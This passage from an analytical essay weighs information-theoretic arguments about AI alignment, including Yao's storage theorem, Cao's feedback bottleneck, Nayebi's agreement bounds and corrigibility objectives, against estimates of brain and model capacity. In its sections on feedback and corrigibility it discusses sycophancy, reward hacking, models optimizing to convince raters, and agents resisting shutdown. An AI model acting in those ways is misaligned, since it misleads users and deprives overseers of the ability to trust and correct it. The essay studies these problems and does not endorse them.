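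Tolerating mistakes doesn't help much. By the rate-distortion formula, a machine that may get 11% of a random table wrong still needs half the bits required to store the table exactly. Learning from examples doesn't help at all, because the verdicts on a billion entries can't be used to predict the next one.

### Why the count does not reach human values

All of this is correct, but it mostly describes random tables, just as Yudkowsky's count of 1,000-byte strings mostly covers random noise. In a random table, changing any one feature reverses the verdict half the time. Human judgements don't change so easily. For example, whether it is acceptable to torture someone doesn't depend on the colour of the wallpaper. A single rule that condemns every situation with some feature, such as pointless cruelty, determines half the verdicts in the table.

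A person couldn't have a typical value function either, because brains are finite and the counting argument against a machine holding a random table applies to them too. Some of what people value arguably exists in laws, books and customs rather than in any one head, but those are also finite, and we can estimate their size.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, bases a theorem about AI safety on the same count. There are 2 to the power 2ᵐ yes-or-no functions of m input bits. If only one of them is safe, the safe fraction is one in 65,536 for four input bits and about one in 10³⁰⁸ for ten. But a rare function can have a short description. The example of a safe function in Yao's proof outputs 0 for every input and fits in one line of code.

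### Yao's storage theorem

Yao also presents a theorem about storage, called the "Can't Store It" barrier. A policy is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and K(f_safe) is the amount of incompressible information needed to specify a truly safe one. According to the theorem, K(f_safe) is greater than the capacity available for safety rules in any feasible neural network.

According to the proof sketch, real-world safety combines many independent, arbitrary rules, such as legal statutes and cultural taboos, and these rules are largely incompressible. Storing them would therefore take more capacity than any feasible network has, unless the network sacrificed general capability.

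The last step only restates the theorem. Yao gives no figure for the size of the rules or the capacity of a network, and the appendices prove several other theorems at length but contain no fuller proof of this one. The storage theorem also depends on safety being hard to compress, yet elsewhere in the paper Yao calls safety "a highly compressible concept and thus rare".

The theorem could still be true, and Yao's own examples are a good place to start checking. The federal statutes in the United States Code run to more than 20 million words, and the federal regulations to about 100 million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives figures of five characters per word and, because English is so predictable, about one bit per character. At that rate, the statutes and regulations come to about 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes. The word counts are rough, but a tenfold error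 would not affect the argument.

Statutes leave a lot for judges to settle, so court decisions arguably belong in the total. Harvard's law library has scanned about 40 million pages of American decisions. At 400 words a page, they contain about 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 10 gigabytes.

### How much a person could have stored

Most customs and taboos are unwritten, so they need a different kind of estimate. Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, start from the premise that information can get into a brain only through genes and experience.

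The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits. This is a generous upper limit on what people inherit, because it assumes that every base independently affects the brain.

Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces ten characters a second at one bit each. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube for around 5.5 seconds and then solves it unseen. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor takes in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Someone who learned from experience at 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes.

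The rate covers only information that affects the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. The eyes take in around 10⁹ bits per second, and critics may suspect that the brain stores much more of this than people can report.

Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but only by learning that lines fall within a 40-degree range instead of 180 degrees, which is about two bits. One experiment on kittens can't rule out other kinds of unconscious learning, so a higher rate is worth trying. The fastest activity in Zheng and Meister's survey is object recognition, at up to 50 bits per second. A century of learning at that rate would give 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits.

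The brain's storage sets another upper limit. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses, the connections between neurons, in a tiny block of rat hippocampus. They looked for places where one neuron connects twice to the same branch of another. Both synapses have received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. The differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

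Zheng and Meister round this to 5 bits and multiply by 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes. This isn't strictly the upper bound they call it, because Bartol and colleagues present their figure as a lower bound on what a synapse can store, and the total leaves out the wiring. Recording which of 10¹¹ neurons each synapse connects to could take another 37 bits per synapse, raising the total to around 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. On the other hand, even if the eyes' full 10⁹ bits per second reached memory for a century, 5 × 10¹⁴ bits could hold less than a thousandth of that input.

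The estimates differ so much partly because they describe different things. The genome and a lifetime of experience, about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits together, are the inputs that shape a person's brain, and the synapses are the result. That development takes a human body and decades of growing up, which a machine can't easily simulate. A practical description of someone's values could therefore be longer than the inputs. But it shouldn't need to be as long as a complete list of synapses, because most of them help people see, move, speak and remember faces.

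### How much a language model can store

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information each parameter can hold. They trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. To calculate how much a model had memorized, they took the number of bits needed to write out the strings without the trained model and subtracted the number needed with its help.

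As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra bits did not add usable memory.

At this rate, a trillion-parameter model could hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. That is a big extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. Other methods give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 for models that memorized random labels. Even at the lowest rate, a trillion-parameter model could hold about 8 × 10¹¹ bits.

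| What is stored | Bits | How the figure arises | Compared with a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statutes and regulations | 6 × 10⁸ | 120 million words at 5 bits | 0.02% |
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ bases at 2 bits (Zheng and Meister) | 0.2% |
| A century of human learning | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 0.8% |
| American court decisions | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 40 million pages at 2,000 bits | 2% |
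| Trillion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10¹² | 3.6 bits per parameter (Morris and colleagues) | 100% |
| Strengths of all synapses in a brain | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits (Zheng and Meister) | 140 times larger |
| Random value table for 300 features | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | one bit per situation | about 10⁷⁸ times larger |

These figures count against Yao's theorem. Everything a person could inherit and learn in a century takes up about 1% of the model, or 5% at the lowest measured rate. Federal law takes up far less, and it can also be compressed, since ordinary computer text uses eight bits per character and English needs only about one.

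Yao is right that safety rules have to share a model's limited space with everything else it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Safety rules that took up a few per cent of a model's capacity would leave less room for other knowledge, but they wouldn't force anyone to sacrifice general capability.

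Arbitrary rules also take little space to store. The rule for which side of the road to drive on is about as arbitrary as a rule can be, and it takes one bit per country. If a typical taboo takes 100 bits, or about twenty words, it would take 36 billion taboos to fill the model. At 10 bits per second, a person could learn only about 300 million taboos in a century, so no society could teach its members enough to fill the model.

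If 200 countries each had as many court decisions as the United States, the total would be 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, more than four times what the model could memorize. But that is 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and an AI system could look up a decision when it needed one, as lawyers do. Yao's theorem is about what a network can memorize, and such a system wouldn't have to memorize the decisions.

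The synapses are the only realistic entry in the table that is much larger than the model. If an AI system needed a copy of every synaptic strength to share someone's values, a trillion parameters would be far too few. But the obstacle would be the size of today's models, not physics, because Lloyd's laptop could store the synapses of 10¹⁶ brains.

### How little it takes to change a trained model

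An aligned system also needs a world model, and once it has one, values might take few extra bits, as discussed in the previous section. Researchers can't yet measure how many extra bits human values would take, but they have done so for simpler tasks.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked how short a program can be if it has access to a trained model and must reach a given score on a task. In symbols, the complexity of task T at score δ, given model θ, is

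C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P for which P with access to θ scores at least δ.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest. The researchers instead built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Some contained a compressed prompt, some compressed training examples, and others small sets of weights to add to the model. Each program's length included its script and data, but not the model or standard software libraries.

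The experiments measured how well three open models solved school mathematics problems, translated English to French, and followed instructions. Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 870 words of English, the largest model, Olmo3-32B, solved 72.2%. For translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. For instruction following, the models reached their best scores with much larger programs of slightly over 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

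The mathematical knowledge was already in the trained model, and the short programs only had to bring it out. The same methods scored at most 1.1% on the mathematics problems when applied to an Olmo3-7B with random weights, compared with 67.6% for the trained version.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found even smaller effective changes. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original model fixed and changes each weight matrix W to

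W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe the main directions in which it acts on its inputs. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the same set of school mathematics problems using 13 such numbers (26 bytes). Training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance.

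The 26 bytes don't include the code that applies the update, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues would count. The improvement also depends on the test set-up. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2%, and 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. The harder benchmarks give a better idea of the effect. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from retraining all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have been trained on similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update mainly changes the model's style, for example by making its answers longer.

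Small updates have a useful mathematical property. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on TinyLoRA to limit how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. In the textbook version of such a bound, an update of b bits trained on n independent problems has a gap of at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2n),

except with probability p. An update of 208 bits (26 bytes), 7,500 problems and p = 0.05 give a gap of about ten percentage points. The update is too small to have memorized the answers. But the bound holds only if the original model hadn't already seen the training problems, and if the new problems are of the same kind.

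These experiments make it more plausible that a model which already understands what people want would need only a small change to act on it, but they are still some way from showing this. Nobody has an answer key for human values as they do for mathematics problems, and even the instruction-following test checks only what software can verify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their models as "adapted" rather than "aligned" to a task to avoid confusion with AI safety research.

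Another reason for caution is that later gains in reliability may take far more information than early ones. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% in mathematics with 4,358 bits and 78.4% with about 1.2 million, or 275 times as much information for six more percentage points. Even the largest programs tested did little better. These lengths are only upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. But if the information required to act on human values almost without exception grows in a similar way, the few thousand bits that produce a big first improvement are a poor guide to the total.

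A short update can also make a model worse. If a few bytes can bring out one behaviour, a few different bytes might bring out another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using their measure to study how easily people could unlock unsafe abilities in published models.

### Cases that no person has faced

The human brain is finite, and it can hold values good enough for a human life. An advanced AI system might do things no human has done, such as running all of a country's hospitals at once. Yao argues that safety requirements can expand as AI becomes more capable and as more people have a say in what counts as safe. Yao also argues that advanced systems can create situations unlike any in their training. On this view, values that fit in a brain might not be enough for a machine that acts on a much larger scale.

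A system that operates at a larger scale needs more facts. A system that runs hospitals for 60 million people needs 60 million medical records. But it would need those records to treat patients competently whatever its goals were, so this requirement concerns capability rather than alignment.

Serving more people could also mean storing more wishes. A very generous upper bound is everything that each of 8 billion people could learn in a century, which is about 2.4 × 10²⁰ bits. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit per atomic nucleus, could hold about 40,000 times that much. The storage actually needed would be far smaller, because people share so much of what they know.

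Yao's own argument about scale is that each person regards some actions as unsafe, and if enough people are considered, their objections together can cover every possible action. For example, if one resident of a town objects to building a road and another objects to leaving it unbuilt, no option satisfies both. Recording this conflict takes only two bits, and more memory would not resolve it.

Some new cases require new decisions about what is fair. Hardly anyone would notice if one doctor slightly favoured patients who arrive early in the day, but if a single system did the same for a whole country, it would become a national policy that nobody had chosen. Recognizing this as unfair takes judgement. Until people decide that arrival time shouldn't matter, there is nothing to store, and afterwards the decision takes only a few words. Other new cases may not need a decision, because existing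 principles already cover them, just as the rules of addition cover numbers that nobody has ever added.

A particularist such as Dancy could object that new cases might not follow from old principles, so each would need its own verdict. But the system would only have to store verdicts on the cases it met, not on all 2³⁰⁰ that could arise. Yao imagines an AI that makes 1,000 decisions per second. If every decision needed its own independent bit, the system would collect about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits a year and take more than a century to fill the storage of a trillion-parameter model. Getting those verdicts from people would be much harder, since one person can supply only about 10 bits per second.

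## Passing human values to a machine through limited feedback

People supply far fewer than 10 bits per second when they rate an AI system's work. Developers can ask raters to score each of a language model's answers, or to pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgements, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can also write principles and have a model judge answers by them, as in Constitutional AI.

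### How much a comparison can carry

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the rater never makes a mistake. If the developer could already predict the choice with 90% confidence, it carries at most 0.47 bits. If both outcomes were equally likely but the rater picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time, it carries 1 − h(0.25), or about 0.19 bits. The developer then needs more than five such comparisons to learn as much as from one perfect comparison.

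A comparison of two answers carries at most one bit of information, a score on a seven-point scale at most 2.8, and a ranking of four answers at most 4.6. A million comparisons therefore supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Whether that is enough depends on how much the system still has to learn about human values.

### Cao's floor on error

In *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), the independent researcher Wenjun Cao calculates how often a system must go wrong when feedback carries too little information. Cao treats feedback as a chain, U → H → Y, where U is what a person really wants, H is the judgement the person forms, and Y is the feedback the system receives. A customer of the flight-booking system may want a restful journey (U), decide that a short flight would be best (H) and click "fastest" (Y).

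Each step can lose information. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't give the system more information about U than the narrower of the two steps lets through, a limit denoted C. Cao expects forming the judgement to be the narrower step, because people simplify hard questions to think about them.

Now suppose that what the person wants is one of M equally likely targets, and that each target calls for a different action. On a scale of loss from 0 to 1, the right action costs at most ε, and an action that suits some other target costs at least ε + Δ. The bound follows in four steps, with logarithms to base 2:

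1. Before any feedback, the system lacks log M bits.
2. The feedback supplies at most C bits, so at least log M − C bits are still missing on average.
3. A helper could supply the missing bits by telling the system whether its best guess is right, which takes at most one bit, and naming the target if the guess is wrong, which takes at most log M more. If the guess is wrong with probability P, the help averages at most 1 + P log M bits. That has to cover what is missing, so P is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log M. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.
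4. Every wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ, so the average loss, or risk, is

R ≥ (ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2)/log M).

The log 2 term is the single bit from step 3, written as a logarithm so that the formula works in any base. If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero.

Suppose there are about a million possible targets (2²⁰, so log M is 20 bits) and the feedback carries 10 bits. If a right action has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, the average loss is at least 1 − 11/20, or 0.45. The system will therefore choose wrongly at least 45% of the time, however capable it is.

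The real error rate can be much higher than the floor. If the person can send only one of 1,024 fixed messages (10 bits), about a thousand targets share each message, and the system guesses wrong 99.9% of the time. A channel that delivers the whole target half the time and nothing otherwise also carries 10 bits on average, but with it the system guesses wrong about 50% of the time.

The floor also depends on how bad a near miss is. In Cao's ranking example, the loss is the fraction of pairs in the wrong order. Ten options have 3.6 million possible orders (21.8 bits), but two orders can differ in just one of the 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45. With 10 bits of feedback, the formula gives a floor of about 0.011. Using a set of orders that differ more would raise the floor somewhat, but it would still be far below 0.45. A large floor therefore requires values to be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense.

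Cao also rearranges the formula to find the capacity needed for a given error rate. In the million-target example, reducing the error rate to 10% takes at least 17 bits of feedback. With a thousand times as many targets, it takes 26. Cao concludes that serving people with many different values requires proportionally more capacity. This is true if one measures the variety in bits, but a thousandfold increase in the number of targets requires only nine more bits.

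### Whether more feedback can help

Cao's formula does not include the number of training examples, so Cao infers that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". If that applied to RLHF in general, a developer who collected a million comparisons could face the same lower bound on risk as one who collected a single comparison.

The inference depends on Cao's assumption that each example has its own target, drawn independently of the others, and that the system chooses its action from the feedback on that one example. This resembles a game in which someone thinks of a new number every round and gives one hint. A player may learn from earlier rounds how this person gives hints, but can learn nothing from them about the new number.

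A booking system that has served a million customers has data on which preferences are common, but it still has to find out what the next customer wants. It can do this by asking that customer another question.

The values that developers try to teach mostly stay the same from one example to the next. If a single target persists over m examples, the feedback about it can carry up to mC bits, and the floor becomes

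(ε + Δ)(1 − (mC + log 2)/log M).

In the million-target example, one round of feedback leaves a floor of 0.45. Two rounds can carry 20 bits, so the bracket becomes 1 − 21/20, which is negative, and the floor disappears. Cao's limit on how much a model can learn from a whole dataset includes a term equal to m times the capacity, so the paper's mathematics already lets information add up across examples.

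Removing the floor doesn't guarantee success, because a second round of feedback helps only if it supplies new bits. If raters can't distinguish a true answer from a convincing false one, a system that optimizes for truth and one that optimizes for convincing raters will get identical ratings, however many ratings are collected. This is a serious problem for RLHF, but it comes from what the raters can't detect, so a rating form with room for a thousand bits wouldn't fix it.

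More feedback would also stop helping if all of a person's answers came from one fixed summary of their values, because the answers could never contain more information than the summary. Cao doesn't assume that such a summary exists, and people often form new judgements when they meet new cases.

Cao suggests that limited capacity may help explain sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure). Once a model has learned everything the feedback can convey about the target, further training can only fit quirks of the feedback, such as raters' preference for long answers. This is plausible whether or not targets persist, but the theorem doesn't predict when it will happen. Cao claims only that the theory is consistent with reports of these behaviours.

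### Nayebi's agreement bounds

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies the problem through conversations in which people and AI systems try to agree. The paper builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann showed that if two rational people start with the same prior beliefs and their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages it takes to agree approximately.

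Nayebi's version has M objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents have different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. This ε is unrelated to Cao's ε.

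For some objectives and beliefs, Nayebi proves, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. "On the order of" hides a constant factor, so the formula gives only a sense of scale. With 1,000 objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to 1,000 × 4 × 6.64, or about 26,600 bits. That is 3.3 kilobytes, roughly the information in 5,300 words of English. At 10 bits per second, a person could supply it in 45 minutes.

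Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the formula supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomically large. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi gave the example of one objective for every state. That is the same case as the random value table, and human values have far more structure. By the same formula, a century of communication at 10 bits per second would allow about a billion objectives.

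The N² may overstate how much communication a large group needs. The proof adds up the communication for every pair of agents, but a message that everybody hears can serve many pairs at once. Also, few people would require all 8 billion humans to agree with one another before calling an AI system aligned.

Nayebi calls the set-up a best case because the agents are perfectly rational and cooperative and their messages always arrive. But the bound comes from the hardest objectives and beliefs, so real objectives may be much easier to agree on, even though real agents will do worse than ideal ones. Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds, with a guaranteed upper limit on the number of messages that is far above the minimum. In the example with 1,000 objectives, with δ also set to 0.01, one term of that limit alone is about 10¹⁹ messages. The number the hardest cases require lies somewhere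 between the minimum and this limit.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment. In Nayebi's model, all the agents score each objective the same way but differ in their beliefs about the state of the world, like two doctors who agree on what counts as a recovery but disagree about the diagnosis. The model can represent uncertainty about values by including people's wishes in the state. But even then, a system could agree with a person about how harmful an action would be and do it anyway.

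### Costs that grow with the number of situations

Nayebi proves harsher bounds for narrower classes of methods. In one of them, the agents need on the order of

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their prior beliefs are. With a billion states and a ν of 0.1, the example with 1,000 objectives and two agents now takes 4 × 10¹¹ bits, or 50 gigabytes instead of 3.3 kilobytes. The bound has three conditions:

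- The agents first work out a shared set of prior beliefs, by a particular method, and only then discuss their objectives.
- Each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor.
- The agents' initial knowledge links all the states together in such a way that removing any one link would break the structure apart.

The first condition is the easiest to avoid in practice. A customer and a booking system don't need the same beliefs about a billion situations to agree on one ticket. The system could also adopt the customer's score, which takes about seven bits to communicate to within a hundredth, however many states there are. Nayebi's agents don't defer like this, because each updates its own beliefs as an ideal reasoner would, but deference is a large part of what people want from an aligned system.

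Another bound covers agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If their beliefs differ only about an event with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to notice. Nayebi chooses an event with probability about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows as eᴰ. With only 200 states, the agents need about 7 × 10⁸⁶ samples.

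But a difference that small hardly affects agreement. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in prior beliefs can change an expected score by at most about e⁻²⁰⁰. Before they learn anything privately, the agents already agree far more closely than any practical tolerance requires. The samples are needed because the method requires finding the shared prior.

Rare events matter more if a powerful optimizer goes looking for them, which is Nayebi's concern. He argues that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because a finite number of samples always leaves some rare failures uncovered. Random sampling will miss rare cases, but a given system won't necessarily find and exploit them. People can also cover a rare case by describing it. "Never disable the fire alarm" takes about 25 bits, however rare fires are. Nayebi similarly recommends that developers search deliberately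 for the situations where safety matters most instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

### The figure larger than the number of atoms

Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power, one objective, and tolerances of one half would need around 10 to the power 10¹³·²⁸ basic operations, a number with about 19 trillion digits. The observable universe has only about 4.8 × 10⁷⁹ atoms.

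This figure comes from an upper bound on the running time of one method. The bound guarantees that the method will finish within that time, but it doesn't show that the method takes that long, let alone that every other method does. Sorting 100 playing cards by trying every possible order could take up to 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ attempts, but anyone can sort them in a few minutes by a better method.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version, stated the result as a minimum ("at least"), although it too rested on an upper bound. It also assumed a task with only one possible state. Agents who know this have nothing to disagree about and need no messages, so the calculation can't have measured the difficulty of agreeing.

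The published version says "around" instead of "at least". It assumes that the agents start with the same prior beliefs, which removes the number of states from the formula, but the figure still comes from an upper bound. The method has the agents estimate each other's beliefs from huge trees of samples, and it also requires that an observer can hardly tell them from ideal reasoners. Dropping the second requirement reduces the result of the paper's formula to roughly 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is still an upper bound and absurdly large. The number has little to do with agreement as such, because an agent that always reported 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would meet the tolerance of one half with everybody.

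### Shared background and written principles

Cao's floor of 0.45 assumed that all million targets were equally likely before the feedback began. A language model starts with more knowledge because developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, which is called pretraining. If pretraining narrows a million targets to a thousand, 10 bits of feedback are enough to pick out the right one and remove the floor. Pretraining also affects Nayebi's harsher bound, which depends on how far apart the prior beliefs are. Nayebi noted in the earlier version that training on human data may bring an AI system's beliefs close to people's.

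Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and learned from about 10¹³ tokens, which gives about 3 bits of model capacity per token if each parameter holds around 30 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the capacity would be nearer 0.4 bits per token, or 3.6 × 10¹² bits in all. A million comparisons could supply less than a millionth of that. Most of what the model learns from text concerns grammar and facts, but the text also contains praise, complaints, laws and arguments about what is fair.

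Experiments on instruction following suggest how much this background helps. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite one team that turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower with 1,000 examples, and another that got a model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt, without changing its parameters. But in their own measurements, models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, while much shorter programs were enough after further training by the developers. Pretraining may therefore supply the knowledge without making it easy to use.

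Written principles can carry much more information per hour of human work than ratings. A rater who takes a minute over each comparison supplies at most 60 bits an hour. A writer who produces 500 words an hour, at five bits per word, supplies about 2,500 bits, or roughly 40 times as many. Some of those bits will be about style or things the model could have guessed, but the writer would still supply more useful information than the rater even if many of them were wasted.

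Because a principle can apply to many cases, a model in Constitutional AI can use one short document to make millions of comparisons. By the data processing inequality, these comparisons contain no information about people's wishes beyond what was already in the document and the model, but they let developers train extensively on that information without taking more of anyone's time.

Ratings are still useful, because people can't put everything they value into words. Someone may reliably prefer one apology to another without being able to state the rule, but a comparison can record the preference. If the particularists are right that no list of principles captures good judgement, examples will always be useful.

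### Corrigibility as a smaller target

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, stay reliable under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, and keep the resources it needs from growing faster than polynomially. If that is right, developers have to relax at least one of these demands, most obviously the attempt to represent everything people value.

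Nayebi's preferred alternative is corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the usual requirements in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, makes sure any agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise does its job.

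To meet these requirements, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: wait for a person's decision instead of acting or shutting down on its own.
2. Switch access: keep the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
4. Caution: avoid actions that permanently change what is possible afterwards.
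5. Task reward: do the job well.

The agent adds up its scores on the five objectives, weighted so that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose every score lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which meet Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. If the agent acts without permission instead of waiting, it loses 14 points for deference. It could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task, or 13 in all, so waiting always scores higher. The total is still a single number, as in RLHF, and the protection comes from defining the objectives separately and fixing the gaps between their weights.

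Nayebi proves that this works exactly in a one-round game where the agent can act, wait for a person or switch itself off. Another theorem limits the probability of a violation for agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The general agreement formula gives only about 130 bits for five objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 0.01, which is the information in a couple of sentences.

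There are few objectives, but each one has to work in every situation. To be truthful, an agent has to know what is true, which takes a good world model. If the agent learns its five scores from data, Nayebi's one-round result keeps the probability of failure below a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the learning error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so keeping failures below 1% requires that sum to be below about 0.004 points. The learning error is the largest error in any possible situation, not the average, so a rare case missing from the training data can invalidate the guarantee. Nayebi accepts that covering enough situations remains a problem for machine learning.

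Corrigibility also moves some of the communication from training to everyday use. In the one-round game, the agent always waits for permission, and each answer carries at most one bit. Yao's imagined system makes 1,000 decisions per second. If each approval took a person ten seconds, the system would keep 10,000 people busy around the clock. Designers could have it ask only about important decisions, but then it would have to recognize which decisions people would consider important.

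A corrigible system can still do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can defer to people and leave them worse off, or help them while resisting control. To guarantee that people are no worse off on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions. Shutting down must not be harmful in itself, and the overseer must switch the agent off whenever letting it act would be worse on average, given what the overseer knows. A tired overseer who approves everything would violate the second assumption.

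### Whether the same bounds limit the teaching of skills

Both sets of bounds limit communication, whether or not the information concerns values, so they apply to capability as much as to alignment. In Cao's formula, the target could be one of a million ways to repair an engine, and a student whose teacher could pass on only 10 bits would face the same floor of 0.45. Nayebi's agents could be forecasters trying to agree on tomorrow's temperature in 1,000 cities.

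Developers already use reinforcement learning to train skills with very little feedback. Pretraining gives a model a signal on every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and then receive one score, often just success or failure. The *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to its widely used training library, estimates that each attempt provides roughly one bit of information and therefore recommends smaller updates to the model.

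*LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that a mathematics experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplied about 320,000 bits. It puts the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, at less than 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, from 5.3 million attempts. These small amounts of information greatly improved the models' skills, presumably because pretraining had already supplied most of what they needed. A low bit count alone therefore doesn't prove that feedback can't teach values.

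One advantage of skills is that a computer can often supply the feedback. It can check a mathematical answer or run a program's tests millions of times without using anyone's time. Feedback about what people want has to come from people at some point, so a shortage of human attention affects alignment more than it affects mathematics or programming. The shortage also affects capability in work such as teaching or management, where no automatic test captures good performance.

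If people had judged each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts and spent a minute on each, the work would have taken about 88,000 hours, or a year for 44 full-time raters. A developer could pay for that many judgements, but paying for them wouldn't ensure that the raters could tell good work from bad.

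## Checking a system's behaviour on finite hardware

Raters can judge only the answers they see, and a system in use will receive requests that nobody tested. The most direct way to check its answers to those requests would be to run it on every possible input and examine every output.

### Testing every input

Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits. A circuit with 309 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁹ possible input combinations, which is slightly more than that. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, or about fifteen words, which also exceeds Bremermann's figure. It has 10¹²⁰ possible prompts of 24 tokens, which equals the number of operations Lloyd estimates the universe can have performed.

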